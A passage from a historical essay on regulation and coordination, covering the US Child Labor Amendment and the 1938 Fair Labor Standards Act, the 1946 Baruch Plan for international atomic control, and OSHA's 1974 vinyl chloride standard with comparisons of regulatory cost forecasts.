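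Supporters of the amendment promised that Congress would use its new power to set a national minimum. *An Amendment to the Constitution is Needed*, a pamphlet from the American Federation of Labor, the National Child Labor Committee and other groups, said that states could give children more protection than the minimum, and asked whether any state was willing to give them less. Congress approved the amendment easily in 1924, with a vote of 297 to 69 in the House. Thirty-six of the forty-eight states then had to ratify it, so thirteen could block it.

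Massachusetts was expected to ratify first. It had regulated child labour since the 1840s, and a national law would have helped its mills compete with southern mills, which faced much weaker rules. But Louis Coolidge, a director of a Boston shoe-machinery company, led a small group called the Sentinels of the Republic, which opposed almost any growth in federal power. Its members were mostly wealthy business people and lawyers, along with former campaigners against votes for women. One member persuaded the legislature to hold an advisory referendum before it decided.

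Coolidge hired an advertising agency and recruited the president of the state's main manufacturers' association to finance the campaign. The campaign's public face was a Citizens' Committee to Protect Our Homes and Children, whose supporters included the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while the manufacturers stayed in the background. In southern and rural states, manufacturers campaigned more openly.

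Coolidge had little to fear from a ban on child labour in cotton mills. He had resigned from a wartime labour board and thought businessmen were giving up their freedom by accepting government help. The campaign's leaders, at least, seem to have been driven more by a wish for control than by worry about cost.

The amendment's broad wording helped the Sentinels win over farmers, whose children worked at home. The national magazine *Farm and Home* coordinated with the group and printed cartoons that mocked the amendment. The Catholic Church was concerned about control of schooling. Several states were considering laws that would require every child to attend public school, and Congress was debating a federal education department. Cardinal William O'Connell of Boston, who usually kept out of politics, feared that government power over children's work would lead to power over their schooling.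 *Massachusetts voters oppose a ban on child labor* (When and Where in Boston) quotes him calling the amendment "a threat to the integrity of the private school system".

The Church could reach far more voters than the Sentinels, who never had more than about 9,000 members nationwide. O'Connell asked his priests to preach against the amendment and met more than 600 women from Boston's parishes a month before the vote. The city's Irish Catholic mayor withdrew his support for ratification. One Catholic organiser later said she had registered 162,000 women in less than ten days, though Bowes suspects she exaggerated her role.

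Some opponents also called the amendment a communist plot, because the reformer Florence Kelley had been a friend of Friedrich Engels. The Chicago Tribune's *Saved by Massachusetts* (1924), a satire that first appeared in Milwaukee, pretended to be shocked that such an innocent-looking measure had come from Moscow.

### The case against the amendment

Opponents' more serious arguments rested on the belief that a family governed itself and that parents had a better claim than any official to decide when a child should work or study. George Stewart Brown, a Baltimore lawyer and a Sentinel, said that the amendment threatened his "fundamental individual right" to choose between a job and school for a seventeen-year-old son. Warren Candler, a Methodist bishop in Georgia, called it absurd to assume that Congress would be "more tenderly concerned for children than their own parents".

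The argument about federal power was stronger. An amendment is very hard to undo, so voters had to consider the most that any future Congress might do with it, as well as the moderate law its supporters had in mind. The text did not exempt farms, chores, or older teenagers in safe jobs. National Prohibition had begun only four years earlier, and many of the Sentinels saw it as proof that Washington would use such powers to interfere in private life. If a state passed a bad child labour law, its own voters could repeal it, and families elsewhere would not suffer.

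Supporters replied that Congress would gain no power that the states did not already have, and that no state had used it to ban chores. This was true, but a mistake by Congress would have bound the whole country. The opponents had no comparable answer to Beveridge's point that leaving the question to the states made employers in strict states compete with those in lax ones. The campaign in Massachusetts hardly mentioned this problem. *The New Republic*, which supported ratification, complained that the economics had been "strangely subordinated" to talk of liberty and the home.

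Massachusetts voted against ratifying the Child Labor Amendment in November 1924. Arkansas had already ratified it by a single vote, while Louisiana, Georgia and North Carolina had refused. Bowes counts thirty-four more states that had rejected the amendment by 1925. Supporters had started their campaign late because they assumed voters would follow the politicians who had backed the measure in Washington.

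States that had rejected the amendment could still ratify it, and many did during the Depression. The Sentinels responded in 1934 with a new national committee and help from leading lawyers and churchmen. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, they fought the amendment in thirteen states that year and won in all of them. The Harvard Crimson reported that twenty-seven states had ratified by February 1937, but that church leaders in Massachusetts feared Congress would regiment young people along fascist lines. Kansas became the twenty-eighth state to ratify later that month. No state has ratified the amendment since, which left it eight states short.

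### The industry codes

The Depression changed what employers wanted. Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* quotes Isador Lubin, the government's chief labour statistician, who told Congress that a firm's success now depended on its ability to overwork people. Cut-throat competition forced even employers with high standards to lower them.

In 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act suspended the antitrust laws so that each industry could agree on a code of fair competition. The first code, from the cotton textile industry, set a forty-hour week and minimum weekly wages of $13 in the North and $12 in the South, and abolished child labour. President Franklin Roosevelt said that "this ancient atrocity went out in a day".

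The southern mills had fought a ban for almost thirty years, but two features of the code probably made this one easier to accept. A mill that had to pay every worker at least $12 saved nothing by hiring a child. The code also gave the owners an exemption from antitrust law in return, which let them limit competition. This exemption served the same purpose as the share of the gain that B could offer A for its consent in the two-firm game.

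The arrangement lasted less than two years. In May 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in a case about poultry slaughter, that Congress could not hand its powers to private industries in this way. The ruling ended the codes, including their ban on child labour. That year about 40 per cent of government contractors, with 1.5 million workers, paid less or demanded longer hours than the codes had allowed. Because the government had to accept the lowest bid, these contractors had an advantage in winning its contracts.

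### The Fair Labor Standards Act

The Court was also still striking down state labour laws. In 1936 it rejected New York's minimum wage for women by five votes to four. Roosevelt won re-election in a landslide that November, then proposed adding up to six justices to the Court. In March 1937, before Congress had decided on his plan, Justice Owen Roberts joined the liberal justices to uphold a similar law in Washington State. Roberts denied that the plan had influenced him, but many historians doubt his denial.

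Roosevelt then sent Congress a bill on wages and hours. He had added a ban on child labour because it was popular in Congress and would help the rest of the bill pass, since anyone voting against the minimum wage would also be voting against protecting children. Opponents had used a similar tactic in 1924, when they won by talking about the family instead of factories.

Most of the resistance was to the minimum wage. Southern employers relied on lower wages to compete with the North, and some told the Labor Department that they would have to dismiss all their workers if they paid even 25 cents an hour. John McClellan, a congressman from Arkansas, asked what southern workers would gain from a 40-cent minimum if they lost their jobs. Northern congressmen answered that canneries in their states could not compete with Georgia, where women worked ten hours a day for $4.50 a week.

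The Senate passed the bill in July 1937, but Republicans and southern Democrats on the House Rules Committee would not release it for a vote. Supporters forced it out of the committee in December, but the House voted 218 to 198 to send it back to committee. A dispute between the two main union federations over the bill's terms contributed to this defeat.

Two elections in the South ended the stalemate. In January 1938 a strong supporter of Roosevelt won a Senate primary in Alabama by almost two to one, and in May another won in Florida. A national poll had found 67 per cent support for the bill, with more southerners in favour than against. Three days after the Florida result, supporters opened a petition to release the bill from the Rules Committee, and they collected the 218 signatures they needed in two hours and twenty minutes.

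Opponents still won substantial concessions. Members proposed seventy-two amendments, nearly all of which would have weakened the bill. The minimum wage started at 25 cents an hour instead of 40, and officials had to consider the South's living costs and freight rates before raising it.

The Act that Roosevelt signed in June 1938 set a minimum age of sixteen for most covered work and eighteen for hazardous jobs, each two years higher than in the laws of 1916 and 1919. It barred goods from interstate commerce if their producer had used child labour in the previous thirty days. Coverage was still as narrow as before. The Act excluded bowling alleys, messenger services and farm work, so the farmers who had feared federal control in 1924 remained almost entirely free of it. Schuman reports that the Act reached only about 6 per cent of the 850,000 children then working.

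The Act used the same method that the Court had rejected in 1918, so a challenge was certain. It came from Fred Darby, who made lumber in Statesboro, Georgia. Prosecutors charged him with paying less than the minimum wage, withholding overtime pay and failing to keep records. The case did not involve child labour, but Darby argued, as Dagenhart had successfully done, that manufacturing was a matter for the states.

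By 1941 Roosevelt had appointed most of the justices, and the Court unanimously rejected this defence. Justice Harlan Stone's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, accepted the reasoning that Day had dismissed. Congress could stop interstate commerce from becoming "the instrument of competition" for goods made under substandard conditions, because such competition spread those conditions from state to state. Stone overruled Hammer v. Dagenhart and said that its distinction between harmful and harmless goods had no basis in the Constitution. He called the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states any powers not given to the federal government, "but a truism".

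Congress now had much of the power that the 1924 amendment would have granted, even though opponents had kept the states from ratifying it.

### Laws, machines and schools

Child labour had fallen a long way before any lasting national law existed. Between 1880 and 1930, the share of children who worked fell from about 16 per cent to 3 per cent among those aged ten to thirteen, and from 37 per cent to 11 per cent among those aged fourteen and fifteen. Most of this decline was on farms, where child labour laws seldom applied.

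Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, tested whether state laws had contributed to the decline. A minimum age of fourteen for factory work should reduce employment among thirteen-year-olds but not among fourteen-year-olds. If the laws worked, the employment gap between the two ages should have widened more in states that adopted them than in states that did not. Moehling found very little sign of this and concluded that the laws explained hardly any of the decline in child labour between 1880 and 1930.

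Other researchers give more weight to machines, schooling and wages. New machines often required skills that children lacked, and the economist Paul Osterman argued that immigrants took many of the remaining unskilled jobs. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer stressed that rising living standards let parents keep their children in school. One group of economists found that laws helped reduce child labour in fruit and vegetable canning, but that economic changes mattered more.

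The laws may have failed because states did not enforce them. Maine had one factory inspector in 1910. In Lawrence, Massachusetts, a man offered Camella Teoli's father papers stating that she was fourteen, and her father paid $4 for them. Two weeks after she started at the mill, a machine tore off part of her scalp. The economist Sonja Fagernäs found that between 1910 and 1930, age limits did reduce underage work in states that also required parents to register births. The economist Marco Manacorda found that the laws had an effect between 1910 and 1920.

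The weak enforcement would follow from Beveridge's argument, since a state that inspected its factories strictly would have put them at a disadvantage. But states may also have passed these laws only once their employers no longer needed many children. Even so, Fagernäs's result suggests that a well-enforced law could make a difference. None of these studies measures the effect of the 1938 Act, because they all end by 1930.

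Demand for labour continued to affect child labour after 1938. During the Second World War, state and federal officials relaxed their rules, and the number of workers under eighteen rose from 1 million to nearly 3 million. But inspectors continued their work and found violations at 4,334 establishments in the Act's first five years.

States have recently begun to loosen their own rules again. Bunk's *The Forgotten History of the Child Labor Amendment* lists Arkansas, Iowa, New Hampshire and New Jersey as having weakened protections in 2022 and 2023, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Get a job* found the trend in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states. The 1938 Act sets minimum standards that the employers it covers must still meet, even where state rules are weaker. The 1924 amendment had no deadline, so states can still ratify it, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.521*,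 a recent proposal, would reverse that state's refusal.

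## International control of atomic energy, 1946

When British and American mill owners fought over rules, a national government could eventually impose those rules on them. In 1946 the parties were governments, and the only body above them was the United Nations (UN), which was less than a year old. The United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to give them up under an international arrangement. The Soviet Union rejected the American terms and proposed others, which the United States rejected.

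The United States offered international control of atomic energy because it believed its monopoly on atomic weapons could not last. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep atomic weapons to itself and that there was no adequate defence against them. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946.

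A State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to help prepare an American position. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric.

### Why inspection was not enough

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant's owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good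 scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, so they could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Countries would also suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that made plutonium or uranium-235, the two materials used in bombs. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors under licence. Later they could also run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

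Giving only the Authority the right to mine uranium would make cheating easier to spot, because any other uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues noted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

The Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in, so the consultants wanted to spread them around the world. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain little, because other governments could seize the plants on theirs.

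One weakness of the plan was its reliance on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped would run a power station but be hard to turn into a bomb. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the denaturing. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, attacked the idea as soon as the report came out. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the critics were right.

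Barnard and colleagues did not specify in the report when the United States should stop making bombs. They thought the order of the steps might determine whether governments accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked, and they left the timing to the negotiators.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' report. He kept the Authority but left more mining and refining to private companies, and he added a system of punishment.

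Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech Bernard Baruch gave to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of five offences, which ranged from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous plant without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for violations of the atomic treaty. The consultants had asked only for warning signs early enough to let other countries respond, alone or together.

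Baruch estimated that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate. He also pointed out that treaties which merely renounced a weapon had failed before. Without agreed penalties, a government thinking of cheating could hope that the others would hesitate to act.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought ending the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, only the threat of war could stop it, and other countries could make that threat without a vote in the Security Council. The change would therefore have gained the United States very little, but it would have been a serious loss for the Soviet Union because the United States and its allies dominated the Council. Baruch had also stressed the issue so heavily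 to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

### Who disarms first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different treaty on 19 June. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would ensure that countries kept to the treaty. Baruch, by contrast, had proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a system of control was working.

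In the two-firm game, both firms choose at the same time, but disarmament happens in steps. After any step, one government may have given something up while its rival has not. That government is then in the same position as the firm that keeps its safeguards while the other skips them.

Under the American sequence of steps, the Soviet Union would have become vulnerable first. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. If the plan then collapsed, the United States would still have its bombs and would also know where to aim them. During these years, several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The United States was asking the Soviet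 Union to reveal both before deciding whether to continue with the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto" and list the early survey among Baruch's changes. But Barnard and colleagues had also wanted the Authority to deal with raw materials first, and a plan that relied on controlling uranium almost had to start there.

The Soviet proposal would have exposed the United States by requiring it to destroy its bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American engineers would still have known how to make more, but that would have taken time. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the American government feared Soviet troops in Europe while its own army was shrinking, and it would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

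Smaller steps might have reduced the danger, since the United States could have given up its bombs a few at a time. Information is harder to divide into equal instalments, and nobody can take it back. Once the Authority had found a Soviet mine, its location would no longer be secret. Acheson's committee had a similar worry about American knowledge. It estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme.

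### From the Soviet reply to the vote

The two sides spent the summer repeating these positions. In a debate reported in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said the Security Council could impose sanctions under the Soviet plan too. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

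Soviet officials soon saw that this argument was hurting them. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Joseph Stalin's archive. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned that his country appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin's permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin agreed two days later.

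Baruch wanted a decision by the end of the year. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, as Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Baruch needed Soviet consent to limit the Soviet veto and had no way to get it. Talks continued into 1948, but OSTI considers the plan dead by early 1947.

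In 1947 the Soviet Union submitted a fuller scheme that included inspection, but the majority rejected it. A New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand sets out the complaint that the United States had insisted on inspection until the Soviet Union offered it, then decided that inspection was not so important. The complaint was only partly fair. Baruch's side had attacked the Soviet Union for offering no controls, but the American consultants had argued since March 1946 that inspection could not work while governments ran their own plants.

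### Two bomb programmes

Neither government slowed its work on the bomb during the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Soviet officials printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of how it had made the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States kept making bombs, and Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that an American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of world output. He usually told officials that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His uranium purchases were secret, so few people could question his reasoning. Secrecy also hid how weak the American position was, and in January 1946 military planners assumed they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

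An overestimate of the American lead made delay look safe. A government that expects its monopoly to last twenty years has less reason to trade it away than one that expects it to last four. In 1944, two senior scientific officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had forecast that the American monopoly would last four years.

### Why it failed

The American plan was partly to blame. Its demand to limit the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, and the United States could have dropped that demand without giving up much. It could also have offered to stop making bombs as soon as the Authority began work. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained that the plan let the Americans keep making bombs through most of the transition. Nobody tested whether a better offer would have changed Stalin's mind.

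The evidence for bad faith is stronger. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one with substantial concessions. According to the Wilson Center account, Molotov's offer of inspection does not prove that he or Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-looking counterproposal helped him do that. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Both governments revised their proposals during 1946, but neither offered a change that would have interrupted its own bomb programme.

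Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They stress a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to attack in the Soviet Union. In their view, an agreement would have required very different conditions, such as equal military power or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status.

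This last explanation seems the most convincing, and it also explains some of the bad faith. A government that expects any real agreement to leave it exposed will keep building bombs and use the talks to make its rival look unreasonable. The poor design of the American plan probably affected who got the blame more than it affected the outcome. Still, the evidence is uneven, because historians know much more about American decisions than about Soviet ones.

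Zaidi and Dafoe studied the plan as a precedent for controlling powerful technologies such as AI. They were struck that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon had formally proposed handing it to an international body. They attributed this to the shock of the bomb and the recent war, and to the standing of the scientists who campaigned for control. But support from officials who cared mainly about national power disappeared within months.

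They also list limits to the comparison. Private companies develop most AI, while governments ran all the early nuclear programmes. AI is already in wide commercial use, and its supply chain is harder to control than uranium's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, finds that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, although some have revived the consultants' idea of international control.

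### Asking for less

Later agreements abandoned international ownership. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material that remains in national hands, an approach the consultants had thought too weak to rely on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Other members agreed not to acquire any and to accept the agency's inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations.

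The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the quarrel of 1946 because it did not require anyone to disarm first. Most countries joined, and most of them have never built a bomb, though many might not have built one anyway. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. It also did little to restrain the countries that already had them. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and kept growing after the treaty was signed.

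The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* appeared in 1972, just after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed the first limits on their long-range missiles. They checked those limits mainly by satellite, which required no foreign inspectors. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors at its missile sites. By then both countries had enough weapons to strike back after an attack, so letting an inspector see a base was much less dangerous than it would have been in 1946.

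Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation at the original talks, argued in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet proposal of 1947 closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought that a similar treaty, if every country had joined it then, might have slowed or even prevented the arms race. This assumes that Stalin would have stopped a programme that was two years from its first test. Goldschmidt's argument about verification is stronger. In mid-1948 the United States had only about two dozen bombs, so it could not have hidden a large reserve. Once the superpowers had tens of thousands, no inspector could have confirmed that they had destroyed them all.

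## Vinyl chloride in plastics factories, 1974–1976

The United States government could order plastics manufacturers to accept a common limit, which nobody could do with the great powers of 1946. But this was difficult because the manufacturers knew more about the danger than the government did.

Vinyl chloride is a gas at room temperature. Chemical companies link its molecules into long chains to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in water pipes, flooring and credit cards. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* put American production at more than 5 billion pounds a year in the mid-1970s, about 25 pounds per person. About 6,500 people worked in the plants that made the gas or turned it into PVC, and they breathed any gas that escaped.

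### The cluster at Louisville

Angiosarcoma of the liver is so rare that doctors expected only about 25 cases a year in the United States. Between 1967 and 1973, four men who worked in the PVC section of a B.F. Goodrich plant near Louisville, Kentucky, developed it. The section employed about 270 people. At the national rate, a group that size would have one case in roughly 30,000 years. CDC (1974) reported that all four had worked there for at least fourteen years before they fell ill.

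John Creech, the plant's doctor, and Maurice Johnson, a company colleague, noticed the pattern. On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace health, about it, and newspapers soon reported it. The trade magazine C&EN described the disclosure as voluntary. This was the first recognition that vinyl chloride causes cancer in people.

### What the manufacturers already knew

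In early 1974, the legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was 500 parts per million (ppm) by volume. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) quotes a 1959 letter in which V.K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, told his counterpart at Goodrich that breathing this much every working day would cause "rather appreciable injury". Rowe asked him to keep the opinion confidential. According to C&EN, however, Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm in the scientific literature in 1961 and had already adopted it in its own plants.

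Rowe was worried about liver damage. The evidence of cancer came from Italy, where P.L. Viola reported in 1971 that rats that had breathed very high concentrations of vinyl chloride developed tumours of the skin and ear canal. European manufacturers then sponsored Cesare Maltoni to test lower doses, and in late 1972 American companies learned that he had found liver and kidney cancers in animals at 250 ppm, half the legal limit for workers.

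The Americans had promised the European sponsors secrecy. In a pledge of October 1972, published by PBS, one company agreed to hold the results "strictly in confidence" until the sponsors agreed to release them. Minutes from January 1973, quoted by the campaign group EWG, record a decision to tell the press about the industry's own research without mentioning the European studies or cancer. The same month, manufacturers discussed whether to stop selling the gas as a propellant for aerosol cans. The market was small, and the minutes refer to its "unlimited potential for product liability claims".

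Company representatives met NIOSH officials on 17 July 1973, and accounts of the meeting differ. Sass and colleagues write that the companies avoided any mention of Maltoni's findings. According to one NIOSH account, the companies reported preliminary European results showing tumours in animals. According to another, NIOSH heard about the European studies but not about the liver cancers. Both NIOSH accounts can be true if the companies mentioned tumours only in general terms. Even then, the companies would have left out the most important fact, that the legal limit was twice a dose known to cause cancer in animals.

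The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner told this story in *Deceit and Denial* (2002). Markowitz became an expert witness for a former chemical worker with liver cancer who was suing several companies. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History* reports that the companies hired another historian, Philip Scranton of Rutgers University, who wrote a 41-page critique accusing the pair of breaching their profession's code of ethics. Industry lawyers also subpoenaed the book's publisher and five of its eight peer reviewers. In History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, Markowitz and Rosner called the subpoenas harassment and said the critique was full of inaccuracies. One of the reviewers, David Kotelchuck, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that it was reasonable for the industry to want to question him, though he still considered the book "scientifically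 sound".

Markowitz and Scranton were each working for one side in a lawsuit, so the companies' own papers are better evidence than either man's conclusions. Union Carbide maintained that it had acted "as a responsible corporate citizen". In the industry's defence, Viola's results were public, Goodrich reported the deaths itself, and the Americans may have had to promise secrecy to see Maltoni's results. But a promise to other manufacturers is a poor reason to withhold a cancer finding from the agency responsible for workers' health. Rosner told PBS that the companies' conduct was morally a conspiracy, but that he did not know whether it was legally one.

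### From 500 parts per million to 1

On 5 April 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace limits, set a six-month emergency limit of 50 ppm for vinyl chloride. Four days later, an American laboratory reported the cancer angiosarcoma in mice that had breathed the gas at that concentration. By May, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the cancer had killed thirteen workers. OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* records that the agency then proposed a permanent limit of "no detectable level".

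Industry spokespeople predicted that a strict limit on vinyl chloride would lead to plant closures and job losses. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a campaigners' collection, includes a statement by the Manufacturing Chemists' Association that any limit below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". The Society of the Plastics Industry said that none of its members could operate under the standard NIOSH wanted, and its lawyer called much of the science inconclusive. But in June, The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Unit Defends Vinyl Chloride Curbs* (1974) reported that, according to a Labor Department study, the necessary technology "appears to be readily available".

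The objection was credible because OSHA's own technical consultant also thought 1 ppm was unachievable. The consultant estimated that trying would cost about $1 billion. Manufacturers warned that if engineering could not bring the level down, their employees would have to wear respirators all day.

OSHA overruled its consultant and, on 4 October 1974, issued a final standard that limited exposure to an average of 1 ppm over an eight-hour shift. Lawyers call such a rule "technology-forcing" because it requires results that an industry's existing equipment cannot achieve.

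Goodrich, Union Carbide, Firestone and other manufacturers challenged the standard in a federal appeals court (Second Circuit, 1975). They disputed the medical case for the 1 ppm limit and OSHA's power to require controls that no plant had yet shown to work. In January 1975 the court upheld the standard in an opinion by Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice. It ruled that OSHA could require companies to develop new technology if it had enough evidence that they could do so. Environmental Law Reporter remarked that the opinion treated this question "almost cursorily". On 31 March the Supreme Court refused to suspend the standard, which took effect the next day. Union Carbide later petitioned OSHA to remove what it called "unnecessary and costly restrictions".

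### What compliance cost

The industry complied within eighteen months, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress. The industry spent between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. That was roughly 5 cents for each pound of PVC the country made in a year, compared with the 20 cents implied by the forecast. Costs rose and the industry lost a little capacity, but it showed hardly any sign of financial strain, and Sass and colleagues note that sales kept growing fast. The industry was not ruined as predicted, and neither were the cotton mills after Senior's forecast.

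Manufacturers make PVC by feeding vinyl chloride into a closed reactor, where most of it turns into resin. Gas escaped through leaks and when workers opened the reactors to clean them. It also escaped from the resin, which still contained some unreacted vinyl chloride when it left the reactor. As OSHA had expected, the companies sealed the leaks, improved ventilation, automated some of the work, and changed the design and chemistry of their reactors.

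An unexpected process called stripping came on the market within a year of the new standard. Stripping removes leftover vinyl chloride gas from the resin before it can escape into the workplace. A plant that captures the gas can reuse it to make PVC, so it has to buy less vinyl chloride. The Office of Technology Assessment considered stripping a substantial improvement in production as well as in safety. The standard helped because it set a limit on the gas in the air and let companies choose how to meet it.

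### Eight rules compared

One false alarm about vinyl chloride does not prove that industries always exaggerate. At Congress's request, the Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's forecasts with what happened under eight rules. It relied on published studies for three, including vinyl chloride, and commissioned new research on the other five. Most of the eight rules had been unusually controversial. The table shows the six for which the office could compare costs.

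| Rule | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead in smelters that recycle scrap, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million, with most plants still over the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Slightly more |
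| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 | $11 million a year | $6 million a year |
| Platforms for maintaining tall buildings, 1989 | Saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

Textile companies met the cotton dust limit cheaply because foreign competition was already pushing them to replace old machinery. Lead smelters spent little because they gave workers respirators and better washing facilities instead of installing the equipment OSHA had planned on, and by 1994 most still exceeded even the older, looser lead limit. The office thought many more smelters would have closed if they had spent what OSHA forecast. Their low spending therefore can't be used to judge whether the forecast was wrong.

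### Twenty-five rules compared

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) covers a larger sample of 25 rules, mostly American. It uses only government agencies' forecasts, because companies have a motive to exaggerate costs, and generally counts a forecast as accurate if it was within 25 per cent of the actual cost.

| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | Unclear |
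|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The paper's abstract says that six forecasts of total cost were too low, but in its detailed results, two forecasts of total cost and six of cost per unit were too low. A forecast can overstate the total while understating the cost per unit if fewer plants comply than expected. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $1 million each, but only 40 do the work, at $1.5 million each. The total is then $60 million instead of $100 million. Similarly, a consultant expected three steel companies to spend $91 million under OSHA's rule on coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. They spent between $5 million and $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply.

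The two main federal agencies' per-unit estimates showed no consistent bias. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated for three rules and underestimated for four, while OSHA overestimated for three and underestimated for two. Most of the remaining overestimates came from California and foreign governments.

Some of the underestimates were serious. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it estimated the total cost at $135 million. Potatoes accounted for only about 15 per cent of aldicarb use, but the substitutes worked so badly on them that a plant virus spread, and the virus alone may have cost farmers more than $100 million. The EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places. Its vehicle inspection programme cost slightly more per car and reduced pollution much less than expected.

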